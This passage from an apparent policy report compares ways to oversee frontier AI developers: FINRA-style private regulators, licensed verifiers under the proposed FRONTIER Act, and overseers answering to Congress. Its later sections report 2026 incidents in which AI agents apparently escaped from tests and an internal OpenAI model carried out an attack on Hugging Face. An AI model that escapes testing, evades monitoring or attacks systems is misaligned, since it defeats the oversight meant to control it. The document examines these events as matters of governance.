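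Defenders of FINRA usually argue that it is a private company, so its staff are not federal officers. But the courts also limit how far Congress can delegate government power to private parties. An AI body would have to satisfy the rules on federal officers if it counted as part of the government, and the limits on delegation if it did not.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a body that did count as part of the government. Congress created the board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appointed its five members and could dismiss them only for serious faults. The Supreme Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. So a president who thought the PCAOB was doing its job badly could not dismiss its members, or the commissioners for keeping them. The Court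 held, 5 to 4, that this double protection left the president too little control. It let the SEC dismiss PCAOB members at will and left the rest of the board's structure in place.

The main rule for private bodies is that they may assist the government as long as an agency makes the real decision. The rule dates from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which boards of producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

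*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied this rule to enforcement. FINRA had accused Alpine, a small brokerage in Utah, of taking unjustified fees from customers, and began a fast-track case to expel it. Alpine could appeal to the SEC, but the expulsion would take effect first and probably put it out of business. A federal appeals court in Washington held, 2 to 1, that Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court did not rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional, so Morgan's argument goes much further than this case. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding.

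A refusal to let an AI model go on sale looks much like an expulsion, because the developer loses money immediately and cannot recover the lost time by winning an appeal. As a legal precaution, the law could have the private body test the model and recommend a decision, and require the SEC or another agency to confirm any refusal before it took effect. The model would also have to stay off the market until the agency decided. An emergency halt would be harder to arrange, because waiting for an agency might take too long, and a private body that acted alone would face Alpine's objection.

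### What SEC control would cost

Each of these repairs gives the SEC more control. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, each also gives the president more control, because he can dismiss SEC commissioners at will. When the Court decided the PCAOB case, an SEC that could overrule or dismiss a private regulator still had some independence from the president.

Horse racing has already been through this change. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the power to write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, and in 2022 an appeals court held that the FTC had too little control over those rules. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change them. The amendment strengthened the authority's legal position on rule-making, though appeals courts later disagreed about its enforcement powers. Since *Slaughter*, giving the FTC more control has also given the president more.

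Under an at-will removal rule, the PCAOB's leadership has changed with the presidency. In 2017 the SEC named an entirely new board under its Trump-appointed chair, Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force. In 2021, after Joe Biden took office, the SEC dismissed the board's chair and invited applications for all five seats. A president would care more about the release of a powerful AI model than about auditing standards, so an AI body under the same rule would likely face at least as much pressure.

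The earlier removal model can illustrate the effect of protecting the body's head from dismissal. If a president who wants an AI model released can get the SEC to dismiss the head, her chance of losing her post might be 0.6. With the values used before, she would block the AI model only if she put the danger above 36%. If the SEC could dismiss her only for cause and her risk fell to 0.15, the threshold would fall to 16%. Because the president can now remove SEC commissioners at will, this single layer of protection might survive, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question for lower-ranking officials.

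If the SEC must confirm every refusal to release a model, protecting the official who refuses from being fired would not protect her decision, because a president can still press the commissioners to allow the release. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. A private body could keep that independence if it only published standards and findings, but it would then need a government agency to stop a model.

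The testers could keep some independence even under close SEC control. They would work for a private employer, and industry fees would cover their salaries even if Congress or the president disliked their results. The law could also let them publish their findings before the SEC acted, a safeguard that would also help testers at a federal agency.

### The six answers

The last column describes Hassabis's proposal after the tests become compulsory.

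| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | Member firms elect seven governors; the board fills most other seats | He does not say, but wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board |
| Who can remove it? | The SEC can remove governors for serious faults, after a hearing | He does not say; SEC removal at will would be the safest rule legally |
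| Who pays it? | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Mostly AI developers |
| What can it see? | Members' records, and answers from their staff | Models up to 30 days before release |
| Can it halt work? | It can suspend or expel a firm, but *Alpine* suggests that the SEC must review an expulsion first | It could keep a model off the American market and coordinate a slowdown; an agency might have to confirm a refusal |
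| Who can overrule it? | The SEC, then the courts; Congress can change the law | A federal supervisor that he does not name, and probably the courts |

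## Licensed private verifiers in California law and the FRONTIER Act

In an alternative to the FINRA model, the government licenses several private verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each AI developer picks one. California enacted two laws on private checks of AI in September 2026. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire an IVO. The IVO could declare a developer's safeguards inadequate, but only the secretary of commerce could stop a model, and only in an emergency.

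### Ball's bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes giving developers legal protection in exchange for oversight. He builds on a 2023 paper in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that private regulators should compete for clients.

In Ball's version, a government commission licenses private bodies that have technical skill and can show they are independent of the industry. A developer may opt in to one of these bodies, which publishes safety standards and audits the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for damages unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so the victims of an attack like the one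 on Hugging Face could still sue.

The private body can revoke a developer's protection for breaking its standards. The commission can revoke the private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations, and every developer the body certified then immediately loses its protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, since each could lose protection because of another's violations. Neither kind of revocation halts a model, because a developer without a certificate can keep selling it and face any lawsuits without the protection.

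Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a technology with almost unlimited uses needs similar treatment, because a jury could call almost any harm foreseeable. He also doubts that judges and juries should write the first safety standards by ruling on individual accidents. But under the protection, victims could recover nothing from a certified developer that was careless without being grossly negligent. Ball suggests weaker versions, such as removing the protection for the largest disasters or letting victims try to prove that the developer took too little care. He concedes that some developers might then decline to join.

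Revoking a licence could also prove too drastic to use. In 2002 a criminal conviction put Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, out of business, leaving four large accounting firms. Three years later, prosecutors investigating KPMG over illegal tax shelters settled with the firm. An indictment might have left only three. A commission could be just as reluctant to revoke the licence of a verifier that most of the industry relied on.

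The commission would need changes if it were set up at the federal level, because Ball would have Congress appoint some of its members. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court barred Congress from appointing officials who carry out federal law. That rule does not bind state governments, and Ball designed the plan so that a state could adopt it.

### California and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill that closely resembled Ball's plan. In that version, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations, each with its own plan for reducing severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The organisations would certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. A developer that failed to meet the standards would lose both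 its certificate and the defence.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, run by the state's Government Operations Agency, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registration is a weaker control than licensing because the agency need not first judge whether an auditor's methods work. The legislature amended both bills before passing them, so the 2025 versions show where the ideas came from but not what the law now requires.

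Illinois's SB 315 is a different kind of law, one that puts duties directly on developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a frontier model safety bill that passed a few weeks before the first federal draft in June 2026. The federal bill's sponsors group SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

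### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill places developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers before it.

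| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department |
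| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate |

An auditor in the second tier checks whether a company follows its own policy, while an IVO judges whether that policy is good enough. The IVO's judgment matters more for dividing control, because a company can fully comply with a weak policy. The IVO's work also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

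The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes the model commits without human oversight, or escape from control. This standard is permissive if verifiers compare only expected values. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes, though many people would refuse that gamble.

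Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, finds two gaps in the thresholds. A company with no sales could spend far more than $10 billion on research without counting as "very large", because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending. The Commerce Department can raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall outside the law as training becomes more efficient.

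### How Commerce would license verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan that covers its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

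The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, for example, the IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy but the developer failed to act. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find in writing.

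The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the department, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For the yearly compliance auditors, the bill itself bans any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. It has no such ban for IVOs, even though their judgments matter more.

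IVOs also get broad immunity from lawsuits. Someone injured in a disaster could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Ball wanted to protect developers that accepted oversight, but the FRONTIER Act protects the verifiers instead. Few firms might risk certifying a technology without immunity if its failure could cost more than they were worth. But the immunity also makes losing the licence the main penalty for a careless approval.

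Under Ball's plan, developers would lose their legal protection if their verifier lost its licence, but the federal bill would only require them to hire another verifier. The bill therefore drops his main safeguard against verifiers competing for business by offering lenient approvals.

Congress would monitor that market through annual reports from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The reports would cover how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, how independent they were of the industry and what might threaten that independence. The office could warn Congress if developers were favoring lenient verifiers, but it would not review individual findings.

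The licensing office has a weak legal and financial basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary, who would be one of the most important AI regulators in the world. The secretary of commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The bill provides no money for licensing, and the developer fees pay only for the register. King notes that the sponsors' earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which then had a role in licensing.

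### What follows a bad finding

An IVO must report at least every six months. The developer must give it timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.

| Time since the developer received the report | Next step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Under Secretary receives the same report, including the IVO's recommended corrections |
| By day 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
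| By day 21 | The IVO signs an opinion on whether those actions are enough |
| By day 30 | The developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary, publishes a redacted report, and sends it to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have asked for such reports |

If the IVO's opinion on day 21 is still negative, the process may end there. The bill does not expressly order the developer to make the corrections. Its fines of up to $1 million a day apply if a developer fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, or files late or misleading reports, but not if it fails to fix a weakness. The Commerce Department could partly address this, since it must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory and set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check the first one or to see whether the developer has kept its promises.

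The developer cannot formally appeal the IVO's opinion, but it has little need to, because it can dispute the opinion in its response, keep selling the model and look for a new verifier. The bill does not prevent it from switching. People who think an IVO was too lenient cannot appeal either, though the attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review excessive redactions.

If the IVO decides that the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. State attorneys general can ask to receive these referrals too, so the secretary could not keep one entirely secret. But the secretary has no deadline for responding and does not have to explain a decision to do nothing.

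Employees could report dangers through a confidential channel, but the bill dropped the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, according to the online critique *Congress moves at tech pace*. An IVO can demand records, but it may not know which ones to ask for unless someone inside the company tells it.

### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers internal prototypes such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, although that attack might not have met the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

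The secretary first issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary judgment that the danger is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary's side has to prove its case, but the secretary also runs the hearing or chooses the officer who does.

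A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on new findings. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, and the secretary must publish the final ones. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The developer can then appeal to the federal appeals court there. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds, so a provisional order that expired without one would never face ordinary review. Under this bill, the secretary could still take a developer's models offline for 18 days, as in June 2026, and withdraw the order before any court examined the evidence.

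The bill would still improve in some ways on what happened in June. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would narrow the export-control power, but a president could try to avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as espionage.

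### Which state laws would survive

State legislatures are a further check on developers, but federal law can preempt, or override, state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

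This is narrower than the sponsors' first draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would override state laws for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that three state laws on frontier developers were among those at risk. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the draft. The July version won over some critics. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the first draft "net-negative as written" but its successor the best AI safety bill ever introduced.

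The meaning of "new" is unclear. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, all of which already existed. King describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws, and a court might agree with him and leave the older ones in force. A state scheme that developers could choose to join, like the original SB 813, would have a good chance of surviving because it imposes no obligation, and so would a law that regulates only auditors.

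Utah's HB 286 would have been more vulnerable to federal preemption. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the federal bill would bar states from imposing these duties. Utah's senate let HB 286 die after the White House opposed it. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

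Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel in December that companies need one national approach and that conflicting state rules burden small firms most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier safety rules create less of this burden because they cover developers that are among the richest companies in the world. Fiefia replied to Schruers that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. States are also a backup if the federal verifiers fail or a president tells the Commerce Department not to act.

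### The rival plans and their status

H.R. 9925 is still in committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will then have to reintroduce it.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she released a summary of a version that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was unpublished ten days later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she would expand incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes,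 and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, have published an outline of a separate bill. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety wants to help write legislation and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked for the government to have authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

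Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would instead make government review mandatory, but Congress has not enacted his plan. A public reviewer does not lose income by failing a developer's model, and the developer cannot replace it with a more lenient one. But the reviewer's leaders would answer to the president, as at any federal agency with binding powers.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes for most legislation, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. His administration's opposition to the Utah bill suggests that a stricter FRONTIER Act could face a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for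 bipartisan laws of uncertain scope and timing.

### Five clients

Suppose five developers count as "very large" and one IVO works for all of them, earning $20 million a year from each. Losing one client would cost it a fifth of its income, or more if that client paid more than the others.

Supporters of private verification want IVOs to compete, but competition makes each IVO more dependent on each client. If three IVOs divide five equal clients as evenly as possible, two have two clients each and the third has one, so losing a client would cost an IVO half or all of its income. Work for smaller developers would reduce this loss, but those developers do not have to hire an IVO.

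The removal model used earlier can be adapted to this case. Let *n* be the number of equal clients, *p* the chance that a client leaves because of a bad finding, and *s* the chance that the government later revokes the IVO's licence if it approves inadequate safeguards instead. A bad finding costs it *p*/*n* of its income on average, and a false approval costs it *s* of its income, since without a licence it earns nothing. An IVO that cared only about money would report the problem only if

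*s* > *p*/*n*.

With *p* at 0.5, the chance of losing the licence must exceed 10% for an IVO with five clients, 25% for one with two and 50% for one with a single client. Many verifiers will also care about their reputation and preventing disasters, so real thresholds should be lower. But a weak framework may cause no visible harm for years, and *s* could be very small.

King thinks competition will improve quality, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier. But developers may have less reason to avoid a lenient one. King relies on the threat of revocation to deter leniency, so the scheme depends on the Under Secretary repeating enough assessments to catch false approvals.

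The international ethics code for accountants sets a much lower threshold for dangerous dependence on one client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm needs an outside review of its work, and after five years it must normally resign. If every client paid the same fee, an IVO would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven very large developers.

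A low share of revenue doesn't guarantee independence either. Enron provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a very important client for the Houston office that audited it. Rules for IVOs should therefore also cover how much a client is worth to the people who sign the reports on it.

### Assignment, pooled fees and rotation

**Assignment.** If the government chooses each developer's verifier, a developer cannot punish a bad finding by hiring someone else, and *p* falls close to zero. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures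 were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of assignment alone is unclear. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. The experiment still supports changing who hires the verifier rather than relying on professional ethics. Assignment should be random among qualified IVOs, so that a president could not use it to favour or punish a company.

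Developers could pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and the fund could pay the verifiers. This would stop a developer from bargaining over fees or delaying payment after a bad report. Pooling fees would do little on its own if developers still chose their verifiers, because they would also be choosing who the fund paid.

**Rotation.** A law could require developers to change verifiers every few years. An IVO in the last year of a three-year term can lose at most one more year of fees, so it has less reason to please its client. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, while American rules require only a change of lead partner, every five years. Rotation would be difficult in AI because few organisations are qualified to act as verifiers, a shortage that also affects the rotation of embedded evaluators. A verifier might also be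 lenient with a client it hoped to win back.

Assigning verifiers at random for a fixed term of about three years, and paying them from a pool, would combine the strengths of all three. The Commerce Department might be able to adopt weaker versions under the current bill, for example by requiring developers to get its approval before dropping an IVO that has just issued a bad finding. Congress would probably have to change the text to take the choice of verifier away from developers, because the bill requires each developer to retain its own.

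### The six answers

| Question | Ball's proposal | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | A commission licenses private bodies; a developer that opts in chooses one | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs; each very large developer must choose one |
| Who can remove it? | The commission, for negligence; developers can choose another body | The Under Secretary, by revoking its licence on stated findings; developers can switch to another IVO |
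| Who pays it? | Ball does not say; presumably the developers | Presumably the developer that hires it |
| What can it see? | What its own standards and yearly audits require | The unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs |
| Can it halt work? | No; it can withdraw a developer's legal protection | No; it must refer an imminent danger to the secretary of commerce, who can |
| Who can overrule it? | The commission can revoke its licence, which ends its clients' protection | The developer can reject its advice, and the secretary can ignore its referral; courts can review a final emergency order |

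## An overseer that answers to the legislature

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president, would decide whether to stop a model. Congress could instead keep an overseer of its own, as it does for federal spending. This overseer could investigate AI developers and publish its findings even if the president objected, but two Supreme Court rulings from the 1980s would prevent it from ordering a developer to stop.

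### The tools Congress already has

Committees of Congress can invite witnesses to hearings or subpoena them to testify or hand over documents. The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that this power applies to private citizens, as long as Congress wants the evidence to help it make laws. A company cannot refuse just because the documents contain trade secrets. But normally only a committee's chair or a majority of its members can issue a subpoena, so members of the minority party can only ask. If a company defies a subpoena, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue to enforce the subpoena, but that may take years.

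Congress can control government agencies through their budgets, by refusing them money or forbidding them to spend it on a particular purpose. Congress lacks this power over a developer funded by customers and investors. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the head of an agency, but its influence fades once the appointee is in office.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. The law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants came up for renewal in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and each deadline gave critics a chance to demand changes. A three-year sunset on an AI law would make Congress revisit outdated thresholds. It would also let opponents kill the whole law by blocking its renewal.

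### Two limits on Congress

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law then allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a suspension, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people without debate or a recorded vote.

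In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House could not do this. A measure that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 other provisions. Without them, he thought, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand the details to the executive with no practical way to take them back. Congress faces much the same choice over frontier AI, because a danger threshold written into a law may be obsolete within a year or two.

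Under *Chadha*, Congress could not let the Commerce Department approve AI models and then let the Senate cancel an approval. To cancel one, Congress would have to pass a law, and if the president vetoed it, two thirds of both houses would have to override him. Even if every Democrat in the next Congress agreed, an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Congress also could not give the power to cancel approvals to a small panel of its members. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

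In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that an officer whom Congress can dismiss may not execute the laws. The case concerned the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. Congress could dismiss him for listed reasons by a joint resolution, which passes both houses and goes to the president like a bill. Under a 1985 law on the budget deficit, he was to calculate the spending cuts needed each year and report them to the president, who had to order exactly those cuts. The Court held that deciding what the deficit law required counted as executing it.

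Congress had never dismissed a Comptroller General, but the majority thought he would still defer to whoever had the power to do so. White dissented again. He pointed out that the president could veto a dismissal, so he thought the chance of losing the post, *p* in the removal model used earlier, was close to zero.

Ordering a company to stop a training run means applying a law to it, which is an executive act. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president must be able to dismiss the head of an agency with that power. An overseer who answers to Congress can therefore gather evidence, publish it and give advice, but she cannot order a halt. Congress also could not pass a law that automatically barred any model she reported as dangerous, because the Comptroller General's report in *Bowsher* had the same kind of automatic effect, and the Supreme Court held that unconstitutional.

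Congress expected a court challenge to the 1985 law, so it included a lawful fallback. If the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, the cuts would take effect only through a joint resolution. An AI law could use a similar procedure, in which a warning from Congress's overseer would lead to a guaranteed vote within, say, ten days on a resolution to halt the model. The president could veto that resolution.

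Congress could also reverse the default, so that the most dangerous models stayed off the market until it passed a law approving them. This would comply with *Chadha* because each approval would be a law. But Congress would then vote on individual models several times a year, and every developer would have a reason to lobby for its own models and against its rivals'.

### The Government Accountability Office

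Congress created its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in 1921. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders suggests candidates. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, and so has no reason to please anyone to win reappointment.

The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records but has sometimes struggled to enforce that right. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of a group that had drafted energy policy. A federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that entitled him to sue, and the GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law to strengthen the GAO's right to sue for records. The GAO has no general right to the records of private companies, apart from some that deal with the government.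 It could therefore audit the Commerce Department's testing of AI models, but not OpenAI's own testing.

The office publishes hundreds of reports a year, and in most recent years agencies have carried out at least 70% of its recommendations within four years. They do this without being ordered to, partly because the committees that read the reports also control the agencies' budgets. An AI developer would have less to fear from a critical report because those committees would not control its budget.

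Congress could give such an overseer access to developers. Under *Buckley v. Valeo*, Congress cannot appoint officials who carry out the law, but it can appoint officials who gather information, as its committees do. A legislative office backed by a committee's subpoenas would therefore be on firmer legal ground than a protected agency outside Congress that demanded models from companies.

### How Congress closed its technology office

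Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for independent advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. They appointed the director for six years and could dismiss him. The board could issue subpoenas, but the law barred the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities. The office relied on its analysts and on panels of outside experts. It produced about 750 reports, which usually set out options without recommending one.

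Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year, very little by federal standards. Critics said its reports took too long and that it did work the General Accounting Office and universities could do. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical studies of President Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

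The equal split on the board had protected the OTA from control by one party, but a majority that did not want to pay for it could still close it without dismissing the director or showing that he had done anything wrong. The GAO has faced similar pressure. In 2025, when the GAO was finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, though the final law left it roughly unchanged.

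### Laws that work under a hostile president

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for reviving the OTA or building a modern version. The title refers to the engineering principle that a system should keep working when one part breaks. In AI policy, the part most likely to fail is the executive branch, on which both the Biden and Trump administrations have relied. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office. A technical office inside Congress would survive a change of president, and it could help members judge test results and computing thresholds without depending on lobbyists. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have sponsored a bill to revive the OTA.

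The essay's other main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect employees who report serious AI dangers even if no one has yet broken a law. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department gave no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court. A hostile administration could therefore delay the case, but not indefinitely, although Asterisk concedes that it could issue a hasty, badly reasoned decision before the deadline.

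Asterisk also proposes a network of technical experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help state attorneys general. The president can now dismiss the commission's members at will, so the network would have to be based elsewhere to pass the essay's own test. The essay also overstates how likely a body created by law is to outlast a change of government. Congress stopped funding the OTA without repealing the law that created it, so a revived office would need several years of funding in advance. It would also need the authority to test AI models itself, which the 1972 law probably does not grant.

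The essay accepts that spreading authority would slow down a good administration as well as a bad one. It still argues for spreading authority while the risks of AI are poorly understood, because any one decision-maker's mistake would then do less damage.

### Officers of Parliament

The United Kingdom's Comptroller and Auditor General has stronger protection than the OTA's director had. Both Houses of Parliament must ask for the officeholder's removal. A prime minister usually leads a majority in the Commons, but no party has one in the Lords, so a government that disliked an audit would have to persuade members it did not control. Ministers also do not control the office's budget, so they cannot weaken it by cutting its funding.

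British law has no equivalent of *Bowsher*. Parliament could pass an act that let one of its officers halt AI models, and the courts would have to uphold it. But Parliament has mostly given its officers the power to report. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, for example, investigates complaints about government departments, and removing the Ombudsman also requires action by both Houses. In March 2024 the Ombudsman recommended that the government compensate women it had failed to inform properly about a rise in their pension age. That December ministers accepted that the department had made mistakes, apologised and refused to pay. If an AI overseer had only the power to report, a developer could likewise accept that a warning was right and refuse to act on it.

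### The inquiries of 2026

Most of the members of Congress who asked about the summer's break-ins could not compel an answer. On 10 August, House Democrats, then in the minority, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about how their agents had escaped from tests. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI. The same day, 19 members had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with the two companies' chief executives, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

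Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the House members asked OpenAI for its internal logs of the attack by 24 August and received some of them on 31 August. A later letter, sent on 29 October by Representative Greg Casar and 19 colleagues, complained that OpenAI had left out an important warning from two employees. They had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) adds that Casar's group asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed, and not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information.

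Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was in a stronger position because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and supply documents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he objected that the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. An OpenAI spokesman pointed to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. It is not publicly clear what Hawley received by the deadline.

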